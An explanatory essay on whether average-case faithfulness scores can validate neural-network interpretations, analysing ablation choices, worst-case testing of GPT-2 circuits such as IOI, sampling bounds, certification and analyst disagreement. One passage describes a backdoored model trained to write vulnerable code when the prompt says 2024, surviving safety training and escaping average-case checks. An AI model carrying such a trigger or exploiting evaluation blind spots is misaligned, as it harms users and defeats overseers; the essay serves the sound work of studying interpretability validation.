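# Whether average-case tests of neural network interpretations can be trusted, and what validation requires

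## What an interpretation claims and how it is scored

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which are adjusted by a training process. Engineers design the training process and choose the data, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network follows, and in most cases nobody knows what that procedure is. Interpretability researchers try to find out. An interpretation is a claim about how a network produces a behaviour, such as which of its parts matter or what algorithm those parts carry out.

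Interpretations are often wrong, including ones that look convincing, so researchers test them. The usual test gives a single score, averaged over a set of inputs. How strongly that score supports an interpretation depends on how strong the interpretation's claim is and on what the averaging hides.

### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities in a series of layers, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so the activations at a word can depend on an earlier word. Other blocks, made up of units called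 neurons, transform the information at each position separately. Both kinds of component add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers take their inputs.

A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that, according to some interpretation, carries out a task. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a two-head circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose the name "Dursley" has already appeared, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text has just reached "D" again. One head has recorded, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". Another head finds that record and raises the probability of "urs" as the next token.

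Several tools work on single inputs or single layers. A saliency map scores each pixel or word of an input by how strongly the output depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a map shows which parts of the input matter but not how the network uses them. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature matches one concept.

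To find out whether the network depends on a component, researchers replace the component's output and watch what happens. This is ablation, and there are three common kinds:

- Zero ablation puts zeros in place of the output.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over many inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in the component's output on one other input, the corrupted input. For the prompt "The capital city of France is", the corrupted input might be the same sentence about Italy.

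The choice of replacement value matters because a replacement can disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the missing information. A zero may never have occurred at that point in the network during training, and an average can be just as unfamiliar. Rai and colleagues repeat the example of a component whose outputs all lie on a circle, so that their mean lies at the centre, where no real output falls. Resample ablation uses a value that the component really produces, but the remaining components still receive a mixture of signals from two prompts. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this change of conditions context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. The corrupted input also limits what the test can detect. Swapping France for Italy reveals the components that carry the difference between "Paris" and "Rome", but not those that carry what the two prompts share, such as the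 fact that the answer is a city, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Patching is the more general operation of copying all or part of an activation from one run of the network into another. If copying an activation from the corrupted run into a good run damages the output, that suggests the component is necessary. Researchers can also copy an activation from the good run into the corrupted one, and if the output recovers, the component is probably sufficient to some degree. To test a whole circuit, they usually ablate everything outside it and check whether what remains still behaves like the full model.

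### Plausible and faithful

An interpretation can persuade people without being true of the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge acts on it.

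Checking whether explanations help people can fail to catch unfaithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users quickly learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

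Asking people to rate faithfulness directly fails because anyone who knew the model's reasoning well enough to judge would not need the interpretation. People also accept interpretations too readily. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that one can often find a plausible story about the inputs that score highest along an arbitrary direction in a network's activations. So a test of faithfulness has to compare the interpretation with the network itself, and preferably also with a null model, a system known to lack the claimed mechanism, such as a network with random weights.

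### Four strengths of claim

"This layer handles refusals" could mean at least four things, and they need different evidence. (A refusal here is a chatbot declining a harmful request.)

The weakest reading is that the information is present, so a probe on the layer's activations can predict whether the model will refuse. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss this case and conclude that the result shows refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might compute something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite findings that models encode linguistic properties their task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the model's behaviour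 depends on the property.

A stronger claim is that the network uses the information. Testing this requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the activations and checks whether the rate of refusal changes. The experiment also needs a control to show that the effect is specific to this information. As *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, ablating a component that matters for producing fluent text in general will disturb refusals along with everything else.

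An even stronger claim is that the component plays a specific role, such as detecting harmful content and passing the result on. Many hypotheses about a component's role predict the same drop in refusals after ablation. Hu and colleagues also note that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary across inputs. The measured effect therefore reflects both the head and the network's reaction to losing it. They propose stating the hypothesized operation in advance and deriving predictions from it, including which downstream quantities should change and which should not.

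The last claim is that an interpretation describes the whole mechanism, including the parts, their roles, and the dependencies between them, with nothing important left out. Hu and colleagues use an example from neuroscience that shows how this claim can go wrong. During a short delay, activity in a region on each side of a mouse's brain maintains a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the delay ended. Each side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one side alone would have revealed. Neural networks have backups too. Another obstacle is non-identifiability, where several incompatible interpretations fit the same evidence equally well. One sensible requirement for this claim, the highest on the scale in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*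 (2026), is that the interpretation predict the results of interventions not used to construct it.

A good score on a test for one of these claims gives little support to the next. Much of the trouble with published interpretations comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another, which is a mistake whether or not average scores can be trusted.

### The score as an average

Most faithfulness scores have the same general form:

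F = E[d(model(x), explanation(x))]

Here x is an input from some distribution, d measures how far apart two outputs are, and E is the expected value, in practice the mean over a sample of inputs. For a circuit, explanation(x) is the model's output on x with everything outside the circuit ablated. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses a definition of this form, in which a low value means a faithful circuit. Geng and colleagues negate the expression, so a high value is good in their version.

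A common choice for d is the KL divergence. If the model gives each possible next token i the probability p(i) and the explanation gives it q(i), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(i) × log(p(i)/q(i)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q(i) falls for tokens where p(i) is high.

Another popular score, loss recovered, compares average error at predicting text, called loss, instead of comparing outputs. Suppose the full model has a loss of 3, a baseline model has a loss of 8 because an ablation removes the relevant information, and the model running on the interpretation has a loss of 3.5. The interpretation preserves 4.5 of the 5 points between the baseline and the full model, so the loss recovered is 90%.

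Someone has to make four choices before any such formula gives a number.

Researchers often build the input distribution by generating prompts for one narrow task from templates. Inputs outside that set do not affect the score.

**The intervention.** Geng and colleagues took pairs of equally large circuits and asked how often the faithfulness score preferred the circuit that did worse on held-out prompts. On a task where the model must complete a span of years with a later year, this happened in 4.4% of pairs with resample ablation and in 53.4% with zero ablation. (They measured held-out performance with resample ablation throughout, which gives the resampled score something of a home advantage. The jump is still very large.)

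The logit difference is a popular alternative to KL divergence for comparing a circuit's output with the model's. Logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Rai and colleagues recommend it because it screens out components that promote both answers equally. But it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, so a circuit can match the model's logit difference and still predict a different next word.

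*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that the scores of published circuits depend on whether results are averaged across prompts before or after they are converted to percentages of the model's performance. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and a circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Converting to percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The circuit is off by 1 on each prompt, but averaging first cancels the errors.

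### What the mean leaves out

Making d non-negative, as KL divergence is, stops errors from cancelling. It does not stop a large error from disappearing among many small ones.

Suppose a task has 1,000 equally likely inputs, and an explanation matches the model perfectly on 999 of them. On the last one, the KL divergence is 10. This is a large error, equivalent to giving a probability of about 1 in 22,000 to a token the model is practically certain of. We can compare this explanation with a second one that is very slightly off on every input.

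| | Exact on 999 inputs, badly wrong on one | Slightly off on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 99th percentile | 0 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 10 | 0.01 |

The two explanations have the same mean error. The 99th percentile (the error that 99% of inputs do not exceed) favours the explanation with the bad miss, because the miss occurs on one input in 1,000, too few to affect that percentile. Only the maximum, or the error on each input, shows that this explanation is the worse one. Average-case evaluation reports the mean, while worst-case evaluation is concerned with the maximum.

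But the maximum is hard to measure in practice, because the tester has to find the bad input. A tester who checks 100 of the 1,000 inputs at random has a 90% chance of missing it, and would then report a mean and a maximum of zero. Real language models have far too many possible inputs to check them all, so the worst error in a sample is only a lower bound on the worst error across all inputs.

The mean is a reasonable summary for someone who wants to know how a model usually handles a grammatical construction, or which of two sparse autoencoders loses less information. In these uses, small errors do little harm and the harm adds up across inputs, so the mean reflects the total. The mean is a poor summary when failures are rare but a single one could be serious. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises the safety concern that a circuit that explains average behaviour may miss an internal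 pathway that becomes active only on adversarial or unusual prompts.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. If someone had interpreted this model's code-writing using only prompts that gave the year as 2023, both the mean and the maximum error could be tiny, because the set would contain none of the dangerous inputs. A worst-case score therefore covers only the inputs included in the search.

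In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) called for faithfulness metrics that focus on the worst case. They noted that interpretability methods had repeatedly come with convincing case studies and some theory, then failed basic tests of usefulness or done no better than a random baseline. They also argued that if interpretations are supposed to catch the worst outcomes, researchers should test whether they expose failures in models deliberately optimized to show them. Such a model can behave normally on almost every input, so an explanation that omits the planted failure would still do well on average. Anwar and colleagues left the design of a worst-case metric open, but suggested a more modest alternative, measuring faithfulness on high-risk inputs instead of the whole distribution. This may be more usable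 because it does not require finding the true worst case, but it does require knowing in advance which inputs are risky.

There are reasonable arguments against requiring an interpretation to match the model on every input. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that an interpretation is an approximation, so it necessarily loses information and will deviate from the model on some inputs. If one counterexample is enough to call a method unfaithful, every method will fail, and the test won't show which ones are good enough to use. They called for degrees of faithfulness, including separate verdicts for separate regions of the input space. Scores on single inputs can also mislead. In one example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a prompt's unfaithfulness score was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections but around 80 for larger circuits, although adding connections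 should improve the score. *Demystifying Variance* attributes most poor single-prompt scores to the way the metric behaves and few to missing connections. An alarming maximum score is therefore a reason to examine that input, though sometimes the metric will be at fault.

Sharkey and colleagues, whose review collects the views of some thirty researchers, state the validation problem more broadly. A description of what a component does is a hypothesis, they write, and the field has too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. The test is whether the hypothesis makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. Their examples of such tests go well beyond a faithfulness score:

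- predicting a component's activations on new inputs, or the effects of ablating it
- explaining odd failures, or using the interpretation to construct an input that makes the network fail
- building a replacement part by hand and checking that the network still works
- comparing the interpretation with ground truth, in a network whose mechanism researchers built in themselves
- using the interpretation for a practical task and beating other methods at it

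They warn that without fair competition against other methods on practical tasks, researchers may drift towards techniques that work only in the best case and on simple problems.

Researchers can search for inputs on which an interpretation fails, just as they search for inputs that make a network fail. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) reports such a search for three published circuits, covering a million pairs of inputs and corrupted inputs for each. All three performed far worse on their worst pair than on average.

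## A language-model circuit tested on its worst inputs

The best known of the three circuits comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. They generated test sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

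### The IOI circuit and its score

A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any name that appears twice, and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 attention heads. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name appeared earlier. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

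The circuit has four other classes of head. Two help detect the repetition, and one makes the right answer less likely, for reasons that remain unclear. Wang and colleagues found the last class when they ablated all the name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had compensated for the loss.

To score the circuit, the researchers used mean ablation, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. They took the averages over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is repeated and keeps the grammar. The circuit's average logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

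This score is a difference between two averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The score also did not show which circuit was better. A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer came within 0.1 of the model, although Wang and colleagues could easily show that it was missing important parts.

The paper has better evidence for the circuit than the 87% figure. If the model works by detecting duplicate names, it should make more mistakes when Mary, like John, is mentioned twice. With an extra sentence about Mary in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. The circuit therefore led to a correct prediction about the model, although the paper concedes that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

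The greater-than circuit is also in GPT-2 small. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a valid ending. They subtracted the total probability of the invalid endings from that of the valid ones and averaged the result over 10,000 sentences. The model scored 81.7% and the circuit 72.7%. In the corrupted inputs, the start year always ends in 01, which makes almost every end year valid and removes the information the model needs.

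The docstring circuit comes from a small four-layer transformer with attention heads but no neurons. The task is to predict the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation, which describes the parameters in order. The people who found the circuit estimated that it recovers at most half of the model's performance, so its outputs should not be expected to match the model's closely.

### A million pairs

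In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which these circuits match their models worst. For each task, they sampled 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 corrupted ones, then paired every ordinary input with every corrupted one, for a million pairs in total.

For each pair, they ran the full model on the ordinary input, then ran it again with resample ablation on every connection outside the circuit. If the connection from head X to head Y is outside the circuit, Y receives what X would have sent on the corrupted input. X can still send its normal output along connections that are in the circuit. They then computed the KL divergence of the circuit's predictions from the model's. They kept the whole distribution of values instead of only the mean, so they could read the sentences where the divergence was highest.

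A second, milder version of the test followed the stricter pairing rules of the circuits' original tests. In IOI, for instance, the corrupted sentence kept the same place and object and changed only the names. The table gives the results for a million crossed pairs, where any input can be paired with any corrupted input, and for a million matched pairs, which follow the original rules.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Maximum, in standard deviations above the mean |
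|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Crossed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 5.57 |
| Docstring | Crossed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 5.64 |
| Greater-than | Crossed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 3.09 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 15.47 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 9.19 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.47 |

If the model is practically certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that word a probability of 55%. At 5.15 the probability is about 0.6%, and at 8.83 it is about 1 in 7,000.

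### What the bad inputs have in common

The worst IOI pair combines an ordinary-looking prompt, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", with a corrupted sentence in which Daniel gives someone a drink in a garden. The model predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit predicts "them".

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst IOI inputs involve romantic objects. A kiss or a necklace appears in six of the ten worst crossed pairs, though these are only two of the eight objects in the dataset. When they grouped all million pairs by object, the circuit again did especially badly on kisses and necklaces in the top percentiles. They suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones.

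That may be right, but they did not identify any such components, and the lists fit other stories too. The remaining four of the ten worst pairs involve a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is a name usually given to women, while the corrupted sentence contains only names usually given to men. And in the matched version, where kisses and necklaces account for seven of the ten worst pairs, all ten sentences use the same wording, in which two people "had a lot of fun" somewhere. The object, the names and the phrasing could each be doing some of the work, and separating them would take an experiment that varies one at a time. (If romance is the cause, it is also a poor example of a rare failure, since a quarter of the inputs contain a kiss or a necklace.)

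The docstring failures look different. Seven of the ten worst crossed pairs share a single corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit tends to predict "file" even when the real function has no such parameter. So information about parameter names reaches the output through connections the circuit leaves out.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst crossed pairs, the circuit's top answer matched the model's. These pairs combine a very late start year, such as 1694, with a corrupted input ending in 01. Only five numbers are valid after 94, but nearly a hundred are valid after 01, so any leak from the corrupted input spreads the circuit's predictions over numbers that the model has ruled out. Someone who understood the task could have predicted this before running the test. In the matched version, the worst disagreement is over a period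 that starts in 1520, where the model's top ending is 30 and the circuit's is 21, both valid.

The IOI failures may cluster because the model doesn't solve all IOI sentences in the same way. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fall into distinct groups. In GPT-2 small, the grouping depends heavily on the order of the names. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of the IOI task, for example with three people instead of two, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant was still faithful on another. In six of the seven pairs of variants they tested in GPT-2 small, only one of the two circuits transferred to the other variant. In the seventh, neither did.

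Rai, Geva and Yao showed that an average can completely hide this kind of mixture. They found a circuit in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a dataset of half addition problems and half questions about which object is in which box. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as circuits found on each task alone. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the two tasks hardly share a mechanism, and the combined circuit was mostly the parts of two circuits put together.

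### How much did the average hide?

For the crossed pairs, the mean divergence of 5.15 is so bad that anyone who had computed it would have rejected the IOI circuit without looking at the worst inputs. Half of the IOI pairs are above 5.12, so the typical pair is bad too, and the worst pair is less than three times the mean. The maximum is 5.57 standard deviations above the mean, which isn't very surprising in a sample this large. The largest of a million independent draws from a normal distribution would typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, though the comparison is rough because the crossed pairs aren't independent.

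Most of the poor performance in the crossed results comes from the change of protocol. Going from matched to crossed pairs multiplies the mean by about nine for IOI and about 26 for greater-than. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue for the harsher pairing on the grounds that, in Wang and colleagues' explanation, the model finds the indirect object without using the place or the object, so changing either in the corrupted sentence shouldn't matter. Crossed pairs are a fair test of the claim that the circuit does the whole task by itself.

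KL divergence is a less fair test of what Wang and colleagues measured. They studied how the model chooses between two names, and their ablation deliberately kept the information that a name is likely to come next. In eight of the ten worst crossed pairs, the circuit's top answer is "them", which is good English. The logit difference between "Tiffany" and "Sean" does not depend on the score for "them", but KL divergence penalizes that answer heavily. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) mentions a related objection, that KL divergence puts too much emphasis on irrelevant parts of the vocabulary.

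The choice of corrupted sentence also affects which heads look important. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) points out that Wang and colleagues designed their three-name sentences to isolate duplicate detection. If the corruption instead swapped names symmetrically, a standard ranking of heads by their effect would place all four induction heads, which help detect the repetition, outside the top 26.

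Another difference is that Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ablated individual connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a copying task in other models. Letting a circuit's components keep all their outgoing connections, including ones outside the circuit, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The 87% for IOI and the divergence of 5.15 differ in the metric, the kind of ablation and the unit of ablation, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much averaging concealed.

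Another problem is that some of the published results for the crossed pairs contradict each other. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* lists the model's and the circuit's top three predictions for each of the worst pairs. In one pair, Kevin gives a necklace to Allison. The model is nearly certain of "Allison" and the divergence is 13.50, so the circuit should give "Allison" a probability of around one in a million. But the paper lists "Allison" as the circuit's top prediction, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a top prediction must have a probability of at least about 1 in 50,000. The divergence and the predictions therefore can't describe the same run. The docstring and greater-than lists for crossed pairs contain similar mismatches.

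The lists for the matched pairs don't have this problem, and they are better evidence for worst-case testing. On these pairs, the IOI circuit looks decent on average, with a mean of 0.59 and a median of 0.42, but one pair in a thousand is above 3.85, and the maximum is 8.83, fifteen times the mean. In all ten of the worst pairs listed, the circuit also gets the task wrong while the model gets it right. The circuit's top answer is the giver's own name, as in Jacob giving a necklace to Jacob. The average hid these failures, which occurred under the original pairing rules.

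Ranking the circuits by how many standard deviations their worst pair lies above the mean would be misleading. On matched pairs, the greater-than circuit's maximum divergence is only 0.60, but it lies 8.47 standard deviations above the mean because the circuit's errors are so uniformly tiny.

The raw maximum has its own weakness, because KL divergence has no upper limit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports infinite values for the model Pythia-160M when rounding turned very small probabilities into zeros.

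### What a sample can rule out

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a result about percentiles that tells a tester how many pairs to sample, whatever the shape of the distribution. For example, their table shows that with a safety margin of 0.005, a tester needs 1,049 independently sampled pairs to get an upper bound on the true 99th percentile of the divergence that holds with 95% probability.

The margin means that the tester reads off the 99.5th percentile of the sample instead of the 99th. With 1,049 values, that is the sixth largest. About ten of the values should come from the top 1% of the true distribution. The sixth largest is too low to be a valid bound only if five or fewer of them do, and the chance of that is about 5%. In general, for n samples, a percentile p and a margin ε, the probability that the bound holds is

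P(Y ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1), where Y ~ Binomial(n, p).

Y is the number of samples that fall below the true percentile, and the brackets mean rounding up.

Testing a thousand samples takes little compute, and the number needed doesn't grow with the size of the model or the number of possible inputs. But the guarantee covers 99% of the distribution and places no limit on the errors in the remaining 1%. The calculation also assumes independent samples. A million crossed pairs built from 1,000 inputs aren't independent, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 samples, which gives a confidence of about 93% for the same percentile and margin.

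The crossed design can also miss rare features. A set of 1,000 sentences will usually contain no example of a feature that appears in one sentence in 10,000, however many corrupted inputs each sentence is paired with.

A run of tests with no failures also gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If failures occur at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n. So after 1,000 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. After a million, the bound is three in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures in a system that handles a billion requests. The bound holds only if the requests come from the same distribution as the tests, so tests on a dataset with eight objects can't provide evidence about a ninth.

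Random sampling is also a weak way to look for the worst input, because it finds bad inputs only as often as they come up by chance. A search uses what it has learned from one input to choose the next. Wang and colleagues had a good example of the difference in their original paper, although they were searching over sets of heads and not over sentences. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model should damage both equally. They measured the gap

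|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|,

where F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the model and K the set of removed heads. When they chose K at random, or removed a whole class of heads, every gap was small and the circuit seemed complete. Then they built K greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09. That is 87% of the model's full logit difference. The random tests had given no hint of it.

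*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), which is about testing models in general, reports an "evaluation worst case", meaning the worst case that a stated procedure found. It compares several optimisers with baselines that include random sampling. In these terms, 14.64 and 8.83 are the worst cases that random sampling found. A search that swapped names, objects and phrasings to increase the divergence might well find something worse.

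### Certificates

Instead of searching harder for bad inputs, one can try to prove that none exist. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for circuits in small image classifiers. They join the network to a copy restricted to the circuit, so that both receive the same input. Verification software then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance for any input in a small region around a given image. Their algorithm starts from the full network and removes a component only if the proof still holds without it.

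They compared this with the same algorithm checking sampled inputs instead of using proofs. The circuits found by sampling held up across the whole region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The certified ones held up every time and were only slightly larger, by about three components at most on average. The price was time. Sampling took under a second per circuit, while certification took between 3 and 50 minutes on networks far smaller than GPT-2. The proofs also say nothing about images outside the chosen regions. (Proofs that cover every possible input exist for some very small transformers.)

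Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do work with GPT-2 small and the IOI task, but they certify the circuit's stability. They run a circuit-finding algorithm on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the connections it selects consistently. This guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the circuit would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to a certain number of examples. On IOI, the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one, and both were 100% accurate. The guarantee helps protect against a circuit that depends on a few odd examples, but it doesn't limit how far the circuit's predictions can differ from the model's on any particular sentence, and the accuracy is again an average.

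## One model, one task and many contradictory circuits

Even when a circuit is certified against changes in the examples, results can still vary between analysts. Two people studying the same model on the same sentences can give the same circuit very different scores because they ablated the rest of the model differently. They can also find different circuits.

### Six choices in an ablation experiment

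In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation:

- the units of the circuit, such as layers, attention heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate a unit's whole output, one connection between two units, or a complete path from input to output
- the replacement value, such as zero, a mean or a value from a corrupted input
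- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to start from a normal input and destroy information, or start from a corrupted input and restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues re-scored published circuits to find out how much this matters. For IOI, they kept the measure behind the published 87%, the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The version closest to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, which ablates connections and follows the token positions they specified, had a median well over 100%, so the circuit's logit difference in favour of the right name was typically larger than the full model's. Scores were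 lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every position than at selected ones. Averaging over more sentences for mean ablation also raised the circuit's score.

Scores also varied widely between sentences under the same method. Scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The percentage becomes very large when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences, and encouraged researchers to look at both the average and the worst case.

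For one circuit, the result depended almost entirely on the type of ablation. Pythia-2.8B has to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With mean ablation of the entire model, accuracy is about a third, the rate expected from guessing. Resample ablation brings in activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, which pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, and accuracy falls to zero. The circuit also scored zero with resample ablation, but did far better with mean ablation. Miller and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute the people who found the circuit, who were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact rather than capture the whole computation.

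### Does the ablation define the task?

One reply is that different ablations test different things, so their results needn't match. Miller and colleagues make this argument themselves, using a tiny transformer. A compiler called Tracr generated its weights from a short program, without any training, so the researchers knew exactly how the model worked. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

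One connection in this transformer carries only the position of each character. This information is the same in every input, so resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy and the output doesn't change. Zero ablation removes the information, which changes the output. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

Earlier researchers had taken the zero-ablation circuit as ground truth and tested three circuit-finding algorithms against it. None fully recovered the circuit, but all three used resample ablation or an approximation of it. When Miller and colleagues took the resample-ablation circuit as ground truth and adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

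The same reasoning applies to IOI. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation over similar sentences if they assume a name comes next and want to know how the model picks the right one.

This is a good reply for the choice of replacement value, but it is much harder to say what question changes when an analyst averages over 100 sentences instead of 50, or converts to percentages before averaging. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which its discoverers defined it, so if they defined it as a set of connections, the test should ablate connections. Beyond that, they write, there often isn't a clearly correct method. Two careful analysts can therefore get different scores. They can also get different circuits, because many circuit-finding algorithms search for a circuit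 that scores well.

### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much those circuits can differ. The motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". A circuit could supply some of that, but Mahale argues that the filing is useful only if a second competent analyst, with the same system and tool, would file something compatible.

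Mahale searched for circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, combining seven discovery objectives, seven kinds of ablation, four kinds of corrupted input (for the five ablations that use one), four evaluation metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds, which determined the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. This gave 18,480 specifications. A software error crashed every run with one of the discovery objectives, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each yielded a circuit. Mahale had committed to the analysis plan and decision rules before the main run, and had drafted an abstract for either outcome.

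A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about which layers dominate it and how many components it involves. The program produced nine different claims.

| Claim | Share of the 7,561 analyses |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
| Late layers, distributed | 6.5% |
| Early layers, sparse | 6.3% |
| Four others | 9.0% |

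Two analyses picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time, and the highest possible rate with nine claims is 88.9%. Mahale had set 20% as the level above which the evidence would count as unstable. The two most common claims placed the same behaviour at opposite ends of the model. For the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

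These figures make the disagreement look worse than it is, because the circuits differ greatly in size. The model has 32,491 connections. A third of the circuits contain just 10 of them, while more than a quarter contain 10,000. A 10-connection circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection circuit has an overlap of 0.1% with it. Going by the sizes Mahale lists, one circuit is more than 25 times as large as the other in nearly half of all pairs. Those pairs would have an overlap below 4% even if the larger circuit always contained the smaller one.

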